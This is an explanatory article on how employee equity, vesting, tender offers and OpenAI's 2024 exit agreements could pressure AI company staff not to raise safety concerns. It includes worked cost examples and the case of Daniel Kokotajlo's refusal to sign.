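# Employee equity and share sales as leverage over safety-minded staff at AI companies

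## How do employees of AI companies hold equity, and when can they sell it?

Employee equity is a stake in a company's ownership or profits that it gives staff as part of their pay. It has made many early employees rich on paper at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had outstanding stock options for shares worth about $98 billion more than the holders would have to pay for them, according to the company filing summarised in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Three months later it had 5,300 employees. Anthropic was not listed on a stock exchange until November 2026, so before then holders could sell only when the company arranged or approved a sale. Staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have depended on their employer in much the same way.

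That dependence matters for AI safety because some of these employees learn of risks they may want to raise publicly, either while at the company or after leaving. In June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI had backed away from making departing staff give up equity they had already earned unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. That was an explicit threat. A company's control over sales may also put pressure on employees who have not been threatened, and any shareholder has an interest in a rising price. To tell these influences apart, one has to know what employees hold and who decides whether they can sell it.

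### Options, stock units and profit units

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants the option (the exercise price). If the share price has risen above that by then, the holder can buy the share for less than it is worth. The average exercise price of Anthropic's outstanding options was $2.89, IBTimes UK reports, and buyers in a company-approved sale in April 2026 paid $25.91 a share. Someone who exercised at the average price and sold in April would have made about $23 a share before tax. But holders need money to exercise their options, and exercising 100,000 of them at $2.89 costs $289,000.

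A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give the holder a free share once certain conditions are met. Private companies often require both a period of service and an event such as a stock exchange listing or the sale of the company. Most of Anthropic's RSUs required four years of service, and all of them also required the registration statement for the company's listing to take effect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Until then, even employees with years of service received no shares from their RSUs.

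Under its earlier structure, in which a nonprofit governed a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI gave staff a less usual form of compensation called profit participation units (PPUs), which Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn't selling equity* contrasts with ordinary options and RSUs. A PPU is a claim on the company's future profits, not a share in it. Holders pay no exercise price and typically owe capital gains tax when they sell, whereas OpenAI's newer RSUs may count as ordinary income, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide by the wealth adviser Aspiriant. News reports tend to call all of this "stock". The difference matters less for who can sell. In *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, Victor and Woo describe investors buying profit units from employees, much as they would buy shares, in a sale that OpenAI had negotiated.

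### Vesting, and what a leaver keeps

Employees earn an equity grant gradually, usually over four years. The part they have earned so far is vested, and the rest is unvested. Many companies add a vesting cliff, a minimum stay before any equity vests. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025), written for Carta, which manages share records for private companies, explains that the conventional cliff is one year, after which the first 25% vests at once. OpenAI dropped its cliff in December 2025, which Walker attributes to competition for engineers. The change also matters for safety, because under a one-year cliff a new employee who dislikes what she sees and resigns in month eleven leaves with no equity, when waiting a few more weeks would have earned her a quarter of the grant.

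Unvested equity disappears on departure. What happens to the vested part depends on its form.

Someone who leaves with vested options usually has a limited time to exercise them, commonly about three months, although some companies allow years. A leaver who cannot raise the exercise price in that time loses the options. RSUs require no such payment, and a leaver who has completed the service period can usually keep waiting for the listing or sale. Gunderson Dettmer's *Private Market Liquidity* (2025), a law firm's review of private share sales, puts the typical life of a two-condition RSU at seven years from the grant, after which the holder forfeits it if the event has not happened. Lawyers would not call such a unit fully vested before the event, even if the holder has completed the service period. Vested PPUs stayed in the leaver's name, and OpenAI's contracts governed what the company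 could do with them and whether the holder could join later sales.

### Why private equity is hard to sell

A shareholder in a listed company can sell through a broker within seconds. A holder of private shares has to find a buyer, and the company can usually intervene in the sale. Gunderson Dettmer notes that company bylaws often prohibit direct sales to third parties. Even where they don't, the company usually has a right of first refusal, which Carta's *Selling private company stock* describes as a right to buy the stock before other investors do.

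A right of first refusal does little harm to a seller, because she gets the price she negotiated whether the outsider or the company buys the shares. But the company has to pay for them, and it can't keep doing so when many employees want to sell. The investment firm Founders Circle says this is why it often advises companies to adopt much broader restrictions. It reports that many companies now require board approval for almost any sale of common shares, and even for loans secured by them. Unlike a right of first refusal, an approval requirement lets the board block a sale, leaving the employee with valuable shares she can't turn into cash.

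Holders can get around such rules, for example with a forward contract, which passes on the gains and losses from the shares without transferring the shares themselves. Gunderson Dettmer, writing about investment funds that face the same barriers, treats these contracts as a last resort and says many of them fall in a legal grey area.

Employees may also owe tax on their equity before they receive any cash from it. In the United States, exercising an option can create a tax bill on the difference between the exercise price and the share's current value, even if the holder can't sell. RSUs can create the same problem when they are close to expiring. A company can keep them from expiring by waiving the requirement that it be listed or sold, but employees then owe tax on shares they have no market for. Gunderson Dettmer has seen several companies handle this by running a share sale at the same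 time, so that staff can sell enough to pay the tax. An employee who owes tax on shares she can't otherwise sell may depend on the next company-approved sale to pay it.

### How a tender offer works

Employees of private companies usually sell equity through a tender offer, a company-approved window in which eligible holders may sell a limited amount at a set price. The best public figures on how companies run these offers come from the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, which reviewed 239 private-company offers between January 2020 and June 2025. The firm had represented the company or the buyer in every one, so the figures cover only offers involving its clients.

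The company first settles who will buy and at what price. In a company-led offer it buys the equity back itself, and in an investor-led offer an outside investor buys it, typically one that has just put money into the company (Cooley GO, *Private company tender offers*). Investor-led offers are still the norm, and even companies that buy in their own name mostly use investors' money. The price is usually based on the last funding round. In the 18 months to June 2025, 60% of offers made within 120 days of a round used the round's price, and when buyers got a discount, it was usually more than 10%. The rules that require a buyer of public shares to pay every holder the same price do not cover private companies, so a buyer could pay former employees less than current ones. Gunderson Dettmer finds this much rarer than separate prices for different classes of stock.

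Current staff were eligible to sell in 87% of the offers in that 18-month period, but former staff were eligible in only 54%. In 39% of the offers, staff had to meet a service requirement, typically one to three years. Some companies admitted only part of a group, such as former employees who had been laid off. Excluding former employees is therefore quite common, and is by itself weak evidence that a company wants to punish anybody. However, a company that did have this motive could defend the exclusion as ordinary practice.

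The company also caps how much each person may sell, most often as a percentage of vested holdings. The median cap was 20% for current staff and 28% for former staff. The median is probably higher for former staff because companies that include them tend either to apply the same limit as for employees or to let them sell everything, which removes them from the list of shareholders. About a quarter of offers also set an overall ceiling per person. OpenAI's ceilings have been in the millions of dollars, and for a time they were lower for former staff.

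Once the terms are ready, the company or the investor sends them to eligible holders and the window opens. US law doesn't prescribe in detail what a private company must disclose, but most prepare a document covering financial statements, risks and tax consequences, according to Cooley GO. *Regulation 14E*, a rule of the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days. An order by SEC staff (2026) halved that minimum in April 2026 for private companies, if the buyer is the company or its wholly owned subsidiary and pays a fixed price in cash. Offers by outside investors must still stay open for the full 20 days. In *SEC Order Permits Shorter Tender Offer Timelines*, the law firm Gunderson Dettmer expects the change to push more companies towards buying the equity themselves. Employees who sell to their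 company under the new minimum may have two weeks instead of four to get tax advice and decide.

If holders have offered more equity than the buyer agreed to take by the time the window closes, there is a cutback. The common method is pro rata, which shrinks every seller's amount by the same proportion. With $1 billion of equity on offer and $750 million of buyers' money, each seller can sell 75% of what she offered. A company can also give some sellers priority. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, reported on a sale in which the Japanese investor SoftBank would take up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI equity while holders were eligible to sell $2 billion. A pro rata cutback would have reduced each seller's amount by up to a fifth. OpenAI instead gave current employees priority, so any shortfall would fall on former employees.

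Holders can also offer fewer shares than investors want to buy. In February 2026 investors had lined up $5 billion to $6 billion for Anthropic's sale, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*, but holders sold only about $4.66 billion. The buyer has to pay promptly after any cutback, and holders keep their unsold shares until the company approves another sale or lists its shares.

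### Private secondary sales and stock exchange listings

In a secondary sale, a holder sells existing equity to a buyer, and the company receives no new money. A tender offer is an organised secondary sale with one set of terms for a broad group of holders. In a private secondary sale, one holder and one buyer negotiate the terms, and the holder must deal with the transfer restrictions alone.

US law does not precisely define the line between a tender offer and a one-off sale. Lawyers look at eight factors, listed in Morrison Foerster's *What Are the Private Company Tender Offer Rules*, including whether the terms are negotiable, whether the offer is open only for a limited time, and whether holders are pressured to sell. The distinction matters to sellers because the minimum window applies only to tender offers. CNBC found that OpenAI had put former employees who worked for competitors into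 "direct secondary transactions" outside its tender offers. OpenAI said it had to share certain information with everyone in the same offer and did not want rivals to see it.

Once a company's shares are listed on a stock exchange, employees can sell without waiting for its next tender offer, but they seldom get full access to the market at once. They commonly face a lock-up, a contractual bar on selling for a set time after the listing. Anthropic also requires most of its employees to use 10b5-1 plans, which fix the details of their sales in advance, after some early chances to sell.

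### An example in figures

Suppose a private AI company grants an employee equity worth $8 million, which vests evenly over four years after a one-year cliff. She leaves after two and a half years. Some months later, the company holds a tender offer that lets former employees sell up to 28% of their vested holdings, and sellers offer more equity than the buyers can pay for. The equity has no exercise price, its value stays constant, and she pays 35% of her proceeds in tax. The figures are invented except for the 28% cap, which matches the median Gunderson Dettmer found for former employees.

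| Stage | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Original grant | | $8 million |
| Vested when she leaves | 2.5 of 4 years | $5 million |
| Lost when she leaves | 1.5 of 4 years | $3 million |
| Most she may offer for sale | 28% of $5 million | $1.4 million |
| Sold after the cutback | 75% of $1.4 million | $1.05 million |
| Cash after tax | 65% of $1.05 million | about $680,000 |
| Vested equity still unsold | $5 million less $1.05 million | $3.95 million |

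She has turned less than a tenth of the original grant into money she can spend, and she must wait for a later sale to cash out nearly four-fifths of what she earned. If the share price had doubled before the offer, she would have sold $2.1 million of equity before tax but still held $7.9 million, so more of her money would depend on the company's next decision. If the company had opened the offer only to current employees, she would have received nothing and still owned $5 million of vested equity on paper.

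## How can control over equity influence what employees say and do?

The former employee in that example still has $3.95 million of vested equity, and her old employer will decide whether she can sell any of it next year. If she wants to publish what she knows about a safety problem, she has to consider whether that would affect the decision. A company can have several contractual powers over her equity, and some also apply to current employees.

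### The levers

The most direct method is a clawback, the cancellation of equity that has already vested. Staff normally think of vested equity as pay they have earned, so a company that wants to cancel it needs a clause saying it can. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract for a holding company behind the staff's profit units, included one. Departing employees would lose all their units unless they signed a general release, an agreement to give up their legal claims against the company, within 60 days. The clause did not give the full wording of the release, which OpenAI supplied when people left. The exit papers of OpenAI (2024) added a non-disparagement clause and entitled the company to recover the equity from anyone who broke the agreement, so people could still lose their equity after they had signed and left. Vox reported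 in May 2024 that OpenAI's documents also let it cancel the vested equity of anyone it fired, which gave current staff something to fear as well.

A company can exclude a holder from a tender offer while leaving the equity in her name. Under the 2023 contract, nobody could transfer units without OpenAI's consent, so a holder excluded from its tender offers had no other way to sell. A company can do this to current or former staff, though former staff are easier to exclude because many companies leave them out anyway. Exclusion is also harder to contest than a clawback, because cancelling equity is a single act on a specific date, whereas a company can exclude someone by not inviting her, and can do so again at the next offer. On a smaller scale, a company can restrict who may donate equity to charity. CNBC found that OpenAI had run "donation rounds" in which staff could give away vested equity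 and get a tax benefit, and that it expected to limit future rounds to current employees. That could matter to someone who joined an AI company intending to give most of the money away.

Forced redemption is a company's right to buy back equity without the holder's consent, at a price set by the contract. It mainly threatens former staff. In May 2024 a former OpenAI employee asked the company whether it would ever force former employees to sell at fair market value, and he told CNBC that he had not yet received a reply. Even at a fair price, the holder loses any later gains. If the company bought out the example employee for $3.95 million and the share price then doubled, she would have missed another $3.95 million. But she would have her cash, and the company would have nothing left to withhold from her. Forced redemption is therefore a stronger threat against people who expect the price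 to soar than against those who want to sell.

Lower caps and later sale dates for former employees are a milder form of leverage. In at least two of OpenAI's early tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million and current employees up to $10 million. A current employee with $10 million of vested equity could have sold it all in one offer, while a former employee would have needed five. With one offer a year, that adds four years of waiting, during which the price may fall or the company may change its rules. Current staff know about these terms and can work out what resigning would cost them.

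A vesting date gives a company leverage only over people who still work there. The example employee earns $2 million in equity by staying through the last month before her one-year cliff, and about $167,000 for each later month, so she has the most reason to keep quiet just before the cliff. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety concerns in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. A minimum length of service for a tender offer has much the same effect as a second cliff. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that Anthropic's 2025 buyback was open to current and former staff with at least two years at the company. An employee who had resigned after 23 months could keep her vested shares but could not sell them in that round.

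Finally, a company can attach vague conditions to any of these powers. OpenAI's exit paperwork, which CNBC saw, required anyone taking part in a sale to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". A holder cannot tell from this whether a newspaper interview would break a policy, because OpenAI both writes the policies and judges compliance. That paperwork was for departing employees, but the 2023 contract had a similarly vague condition that covered current staff. OpenAI could require a holder to withdraw if the company determined in good faith that her full membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. Withdrawal cancelled her unvested units and started the 60-day period for signing a release.

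### Threats, discretion and self-interest

An employer makes an explicit threat when it tells an employee what she must do and what she will lose if she refuses, as in "Sign this within 60 days or lose your units." Such a threat can be very effective, but it leaves written evidence that the employee can show to a lawyer or a journalist. Under enough pressure, the company may withdraw the threat, as OpenAI did after Vox's reporting.

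A company's discretion over who can sell shares can silence people even if nobody threatens them or thinks of using that power against critics. Suppose the contract lets the company exclude anyone it likes from share sales, and a former employee is wondering whether to criticise its safety testing. She does not know which remarks would get her excluded. Guessing wrong could cost her millions, while keeping quiet would cost her no money. So she may avoid even mild criticism that the company would have ignored.

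A company's record of not retaliating against critics is only limited reassurance, because fear may have kept critics quiet and left the company with nobody to punish. OpenAI told CNBC in 2024 that it had offered all eligible current and former employees the chance to sell at the same price, regardless of what they had signed. This is useful evidence about past sales, but OpenAI also decided who was eligible, and its spokesperson said only that the company didn't expect the practice to change. A contractual promise not to exclude critics would have been stronger assurance.

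Employees can also overestimate the risk of being excluded from a share sale. Excluding a well-known critic would make news and alarm current staff. Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps tech workers sell shares before a listing, told CNBC that an adversarial relationship with former employees can damage morale, since current employees will eventually leave too. A shareholder who considers this might conclude that the risk is small, but with millions at stake, even a small risk can be enough to keep her quiet.

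Owning shares can influence an employee without any contract clause or misconduct, because she gains when the company's valuation rises. A researcher whose warning might delay a product would lose money if the delay lowered the share price, even if her employer had made a binding promise never to interfere with her equity. Her stake can also affect what she believes, because it gives her a financial reason to welcome evidence that the product is safe. Coxon pointed to this interest when he told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he kept a financial interest in the industry. Outside AI, *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies that misreported their finances were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations if they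 gave ordinary staff more stock options, though Sloan (2016) called the evidence largely circumstantial.

### What speaking out costs

A simple sum shows how these influences compare:

Cost of speaking = U + (p × L) + (d × K)

U is the unvested equity the employee would lose by speaking, p is the chance that the company would exclude her, and L is what exclusion would cost her. K is the vested equity she keeps, and d is the fraction by which her statement would reduce its value.

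The example employee has $5 million of vested and $3 million of unvested equity after two and a half years. We assume that equity she cannot sell in tender offers is worth half as much to her, because she may have to wait years for a listing that might never happen. We also assume that her criticism would lower the share price by 1%, and that she sees a 10% chance of exclusion if the company merely has the discretion to exclude her. These numbers are invented, and the sum does not account for tax or the small overlap between its last two terms.

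The table compares three situations. In the first, she still works at the company and expects to lose her job if she speaks. In the second, she is resigning anyway, and the company has told her to sign a non-disparagement clause or lose access to tender offers. She thinks there is an 80% chance the company will carry out that threat. In the third, she left some time ago and has already sold $1.05 million of her shares.

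| | Still employed | Leaving, told to sign | Already gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity lost by speaking | $3 million | $0 | $0 |
| Chance of exclusion × its cost | 10% of $2.5 million = $250,000 | 80% of $2.5 million = $2 million | 10% of $1.975 million = about $198,000 |
| Fall in value of what she keeps | 1% of $5 million = $50,000 | 1% of $5 million = $50,000 | 1% of $3.95 million = about $40,000 |
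| Total | $3.3 million | $2.05 million | about $237,000 |

For the current employee, unvested equity accounts for more than 90% of the cost. It would remain the largest item as long as she thought her chance of losing her job was at least one in twelve. The $3 million somewhat overstates her loss, because it is pay for work she has not yet done, and a new employer might offer her a similar grant. An employee who already has an offer from a rival company has much less to lose.

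The resigning employee will lose her unvested equity whether or not she speaks, so only the threat to her vested equity affects her decision. An explicit threat to exclude her from share sales raises her expected loss from $250,000 to $2 million only because she finds it more believable than a vague clause. If the company threatened a clawback instead, she would stand to lose the full $5 million, and the same 80% chance of the company following through would make her expected loss $4 million.

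For the woman who has already left, fear of exclusion is still the largest part of the cost, but the total is far smaller. The fall in share value would matter more to her than exclusion only if she expected her criticism to cut the price by over 5%, which few individuals could do. A listing would largely remove the cost of exclusion too, since she could sell on the exchange once any lock-up ended. She would then face a cost of about $40,000, all of it from her interest as a shareholder. After Anthropic's listing, the first release of locked-up shares covered both current and former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

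The sum probably understates that interest, because it includes only the effect of one person's statement on the price. It leaves out how years of owning the shares may have influenced her judgment more generally.

### When most of a person's wealth is in one company

The sum also treats every dollar as equally important, which is unrealistic for someone with most of her wealth in one company. Economists often assume instead that losing a given percentage of your wealth is equally painful however rich you are. Suppose the example employee has $500,000 besides her $5 million of vested equity, and there is a 10% chance that the company will cancel all of it. Her expected loss is $500,000. But under this assumption, she would value her uncertain wealth the same as having $4.33 million for certain (5.5^0.9 × 0.5^0.1, in millions), so she would give up about $1.17 million to avoid the risk. If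 she had $20 million elsewhere, she would give up only about $550,000.

The same contract can therefore affect two colleagues differently. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports estimates that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth over $1 million after the listing, and that nearly 600 held over $100 million. Someone in the richer group could lose most of her shares and still never need to work again. For a junior colleague with $1.5 million in shares and a mortgage, the prospect of losing those shares may determine what they say or do.

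### Can equity make staff more independent?

Selling some equity gives an employee money that her employer cannot take back. The $680,000 that the example employee kept after tax would cover several years of modest living costs and some legal advice. OpenAI's 2025 tender offer paid $6.6 billion to more than 600 people, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, an average of up to $11 million each before tax. People with that much money can afford to resign or displease their employer. Augment sees such sales as a way to retain staff who are receiving outside offers. Both effects are plausible, since the money can make an employee more content to stay and more able to leave.

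But the money gives her this independence only after the sale, so until then she has a reason to be careful. If the next tender offer is a month away, the example employee can protect $1.05 million by keeping quiet for a month. That incentive can continue after one sale, because percentage caps leave most of a person's equity unsold each time and more sales may follow. OpenAI told its staff in 2024 that it would try to hold an offer roughly every year. If sales influence people in this way, we would expect insiders to criticise their companies more often just after a sale than just before one.

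Some people speak out despite holding equity they cannot sell. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, had about $700,000 of its equity that he could not sell until after a listing and lock-up. He called it a "huge proportion" of his net worth (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I’m just stuck’*). The day after leaving, he publicly called the leading AI companies overvalued and urged former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could. His equity made him more believable because he stood to lose money if people listened. However, he was criticising the companies' valuations, not their safety, and publicity was useful for the business he was launching.

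*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* also includes the argument that shareholders should want problems exposed, because someone who will own shares for years gains if the company stops an abuse before it becomes severe. The paper also includes research that supports the opposite view. How well the argument applies depends on when the employee expects to sell. A researcher who cannot sell for five years has a financial reason to worry about a disaster in year three, while one who expects to sell next month mainly needs the price to hold until then.

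Equity can also give employees bargaining power as a group. When a company threatens everyone's vested equity, even staff with no interest in safety have a reason to object. Vox described a "firestorm" inside OpenAI over the clawback clause, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the day after the first article appeared. Employees are less likely to protest together when a company quietly excludes one unpopular critic from a share sale, and they may not even find out.

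Companies have ordinary reasons for many of these restrictions. OpenAI's 2023 contract barred transfers that would have raised the number of registered holders above 2,000, because US securities law can then require a private company to publish regular reports. Free resale to many small buyers could easily have caused that. But the limit does not explain excluding a particular leaver from a sale to an existing investor, because such a sale adds no new holder. Confidentiality is a good reason to keep a rival's employees out of a tender offer, but a separate sale for them addresses that concern. OpenAI also had practical reasons for giving leavers later sale dates. It wanted to avoid delaying current employees' sales and to learn how much they wanted to sell before it committed to terms for leavers.

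The use of equity to retain staff is harder to assess. Companies grant equity partly to make leaving expensive, and most employees accept this when they join. But vesting makes leaving just as expensive for someone who has lost confidence in the company's safety work as for someone who wants a higher salary elsewhere.

Restrictions that apply to nearly everyone and leave the company little to decide later are less worrying. For example, Anthropic requires most staff to sell through 10b5-1 plans, a rule meant to reduce insider trading and let executives discuss sensitive information more openly, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Because the plans fix sales in advance, the company has few openings to single out a critic. Broad conditions, such as compliance with policies "as determined by OpenAI", make it easier for a company to do so. A company's lawyers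 may not be able to list every kind of misconduct in advance, but they could state in the same clause that criticising the company doesn't count as misconduct.

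## What did OpenAI's exit agreements demand of departing staff?

OpenAI's exit agreements became public in May 2024, days after the two leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, announced their departures. Hardly any former employees would talk about the company. On 17 May, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that this was because departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or risk losing equity they had already earned. Five days later, Vox published key documents setting out the terms.

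### How the papers fitted together

The pressure on a leaver came from three documents, which she met at different times and which different executives signed.

| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | Effect on vested units |
|---|---|---|
| Contract for the holding company, April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Cancelled them unless the leaver signed a general release within 60 days |
| Separation letter, 2024 | Jason Kwon, as general counsel, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Started the 60 days and repeated the condition |
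| General release, 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Let her keep them in return for giving up claims, staying silent and keeping the agreement secret |

The 2023 contract asked departing employees for a general release covering matters up to the day they left. It did not mention criticism, and would not have alarmed most employees. But OpenAI had reserved the right to decide whether the release's "form and substance" were acceptable, so it could present a departing employee with a much more demanding document and treat that as the release they owed.

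The separation letter declared the departing employee a "Withdrawn Member", meaning that the 60 days the contract allowed for signing a release had begun. But the release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days, and anyone who missed that deadline would have needed OpenAI to send a new copy before the 60 days ran out. Vox found that one employee who asked for another week got an email repeating the seven-day limit. When another asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

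A departing employee who refused to sign would automatically lose her units, without OpenAI having to prove she had done anything wrong. The cancellation would take effect from the day she left, so she would also have to return any payments received on the units since then.

To recover equity from someone who signed and later criticised the company, OpenAI would have had to prove that she had broken the agreement, normally in private arbitration in San Francisco, with the loser paying the winner's legal fees. She was therefore much less likely to lose her equity immediately than someone who refused to sign. But she was also liable without limit for the damage her breach caused OpenAI, so in principle she could have lost more than her equity was worth.

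The 2023 contract also let OpenAI cancel vested units even if the holder had signed a release. It could do this if it had removed the holder for cause, or if it judged in good faith that the holder's full membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. It could also backdate the cancellation to the conduct it objected to. The end of someone's employment was not by itself a ground for this kind of cancellation, so the power was somewhat narrower than Vox's description of it as a power over anyone the company fired. Still, a critic would have had good reason to worry, because OpenAI was the judge of what would harm its interests.

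### What a signatory gave up

The non-disparagement clause in OpenAI's release barred "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party. It protected the company and its officers, directors and investors. It had no end date and no exception for true statements or statements about safety. It made exceptions only for rights that employees can't legally waive, such as organising with colleagues over working conditions, and for complying with the law or official orders.

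Piper summarised this as a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI, but the clause applied only to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and some signatories thought this left room for criticism. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, a former OpenAI employee working at METR, which evaluates AI systems, recalled assuming that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. A more cautious reader would have worried that even an accurate account of a safety failure could harm the company's reputation.

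Departing employees also promised to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". They could tell their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but they were in breach if a family member told a friend. This clause made it hard for people considering a job at OpenAI to learn what they would have to sign on leaving. It also meant that outsiders could mistake former employees' silence for a lack of complaints.

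Staff who signed gave up nearly every legal claim they might have had against the company, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, except those the law did not let them waive. They could still give information to government agencies, but they agreed not to accept any money that came from doing so.

In return, OpenAI let the leaver keep her vested units and offered her nothing else. A clause in the 2023 contract required a release of legal claims, so one could fairly argue that the units were not fully hers until she signed an ordinary release. The argument is much weaker for lifelong silence, which the clause did not mention. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

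OpenAI seems to have asked departing staff not to disparage it even before it had any equity to withhold. A former employee who worked there in 2017, when it was purely a nonprofit, commented on the LessWrong post that his exit agreement contained a non-disparagement clause but didn't mention equity, because he had none. Kwon told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the equity provision dated from 2019. So for about five years, OpenAI's standard paperwork tied the equity that departing staff had already earned to their silence.

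### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Most departing staff who came under this pressure signed, according to Vox. The best-known exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly in building AI systems generally smarter than humans. In a statement of 4 June, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in full in *OpenAI #8*, he said the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI had made it clear to him that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused to sign. He and his wife decided that being free to speak mattered more. He told the company he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical, and it accepted his decision.

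In a LessWrong discussion that simeon_c had started about compensating him, Kokotajlo wrote that he was unsure how to value his OpenAI equity but that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another reader that this net worth included the equity. He gave no dollar figure there.

Kokotajlo wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He admitted that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Even after refusing to sign the exit agreement, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could say that OpenAI was behaving recklessly but could not use its secrets to prove it.

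Piper reported on 17 May that he had had to surrender his equity, and he had himself written of the equity he "gave up". But he resigned in April, so his 60 days could not have run out before 31 May. On 23 May, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. So although he had accepted the loss, he kept his units if OpenAI kept its promise. The promise did not guarantee that he could sell them.

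Another former employee, whose documents Vox reviewed, also declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead threatened to exclude him from future share sales. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team whom OpenAI had fired, also refused to sign, according to thezvi's summary of an interview with him. Aschenbrenner says he was just short of his vesting cliff and that OpenAI offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed the exit papers. OpenAI said it fired him mainly for leaking, but he says he was told that without his memo on poor security, he would have received only a warning.

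Unlike Kokotajlo, who stood to lose pay he had already earned, Aschenbrenner had not yet earned the equity, so OpenAI was offering him something extra for signing, as companies often do with severance pay. Such an offer can still buy silence, but the person who turns it down is no poorer than before.

### What OpenAI said, and what Altman knew

OpenAI first replied after Piper's article appeared on 17 May. A spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources saw this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The company may never have cancelled any vested equity, but its promise not to do so contradicted what its staff had told departing employees in writing that spring.

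Altman posted a statement on 18 May repeating that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity. He conceded that the exit documents should never have contained the provision, apologised, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the provision about a month earlier and that he was to blame for the delay.

The documents that Vox published on 22 May made it harder to believe that the executives had not known about the clauses. Kwon's signature was on a separation letter that told a departing employee in one plain sentence that she had to sign a release within 60 days to keep her vested units. Altman had signed the 2023 contract three times, once for the company that managed the holding company and twice as attorney-in-fact for its members. Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that Altman had known. When Vox asked OpenAI how the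 clauses could have got into the contract without his knowledge, Kwon apologised but did not directly answer.

The contract runs to more than fifty pages, and chief executives often rely on lawyers for such documents, so Altman may have signed it without reading the clause. The clause also did not reveal that OpenAI would use the release to forbid criticism, so he could have known that leavers risked losing their units without knowing about the non-disparagement terms. However, his apology was specifically about a provision for "potential equity cancellation", and the contract he signed contained one. On the most favourable reading, he approved a power to cancel his employees' earned pay without noticing it, which would have been a serious oversight because equity made up much of what OpenAI paid its staff.

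The dispute returned in court in April 2025, when twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). One former employee, Todor Markov, stated in a court declaration that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the exit terms. The accusation is serious, but Markov was supporting a case against the company, and his view of Altman's honesty is weaker evidence than the contract Altman signed.

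### The release of 23 May and its exceptions

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to CNBC, which saw the memo. OpenAI also promised not to enforce non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms they had agreed to, and said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It shared the memo with current staff.

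The memo went further than Altman's statement by telling signatories that they would keep their vested units, without having to contact him first. Altman had promised that OpenAI would not take equity from people who refused to sign. According to a comment in the discussion that simeon_c started, he had also invited former employees who were worried about an agreement they had signed to contact him, and said the company would fix that too.

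When OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, it made one explicit exception, for mutual clauses, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. The exception has some logic, because releasing only the employee would leave the company bound by its side of the bargain. But people who negotiate their own exit terms are likely to be senior, and senior people often know the most about how a company makes decisions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI did not say how many remained bound.

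Former employees also received differently worded emails, according to several who commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. OpenAI told the man who had worked there in 2017 that it "is releasing" him from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. It told others that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which sounds more like a statement of present plans than a permanent release. The original agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so the METR researcher was unsure what legal status an email had, but had received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Suing someone over a one-sided clause would also have embarrassed OpenAI after it had publicly promised to release former staff from such clauses.

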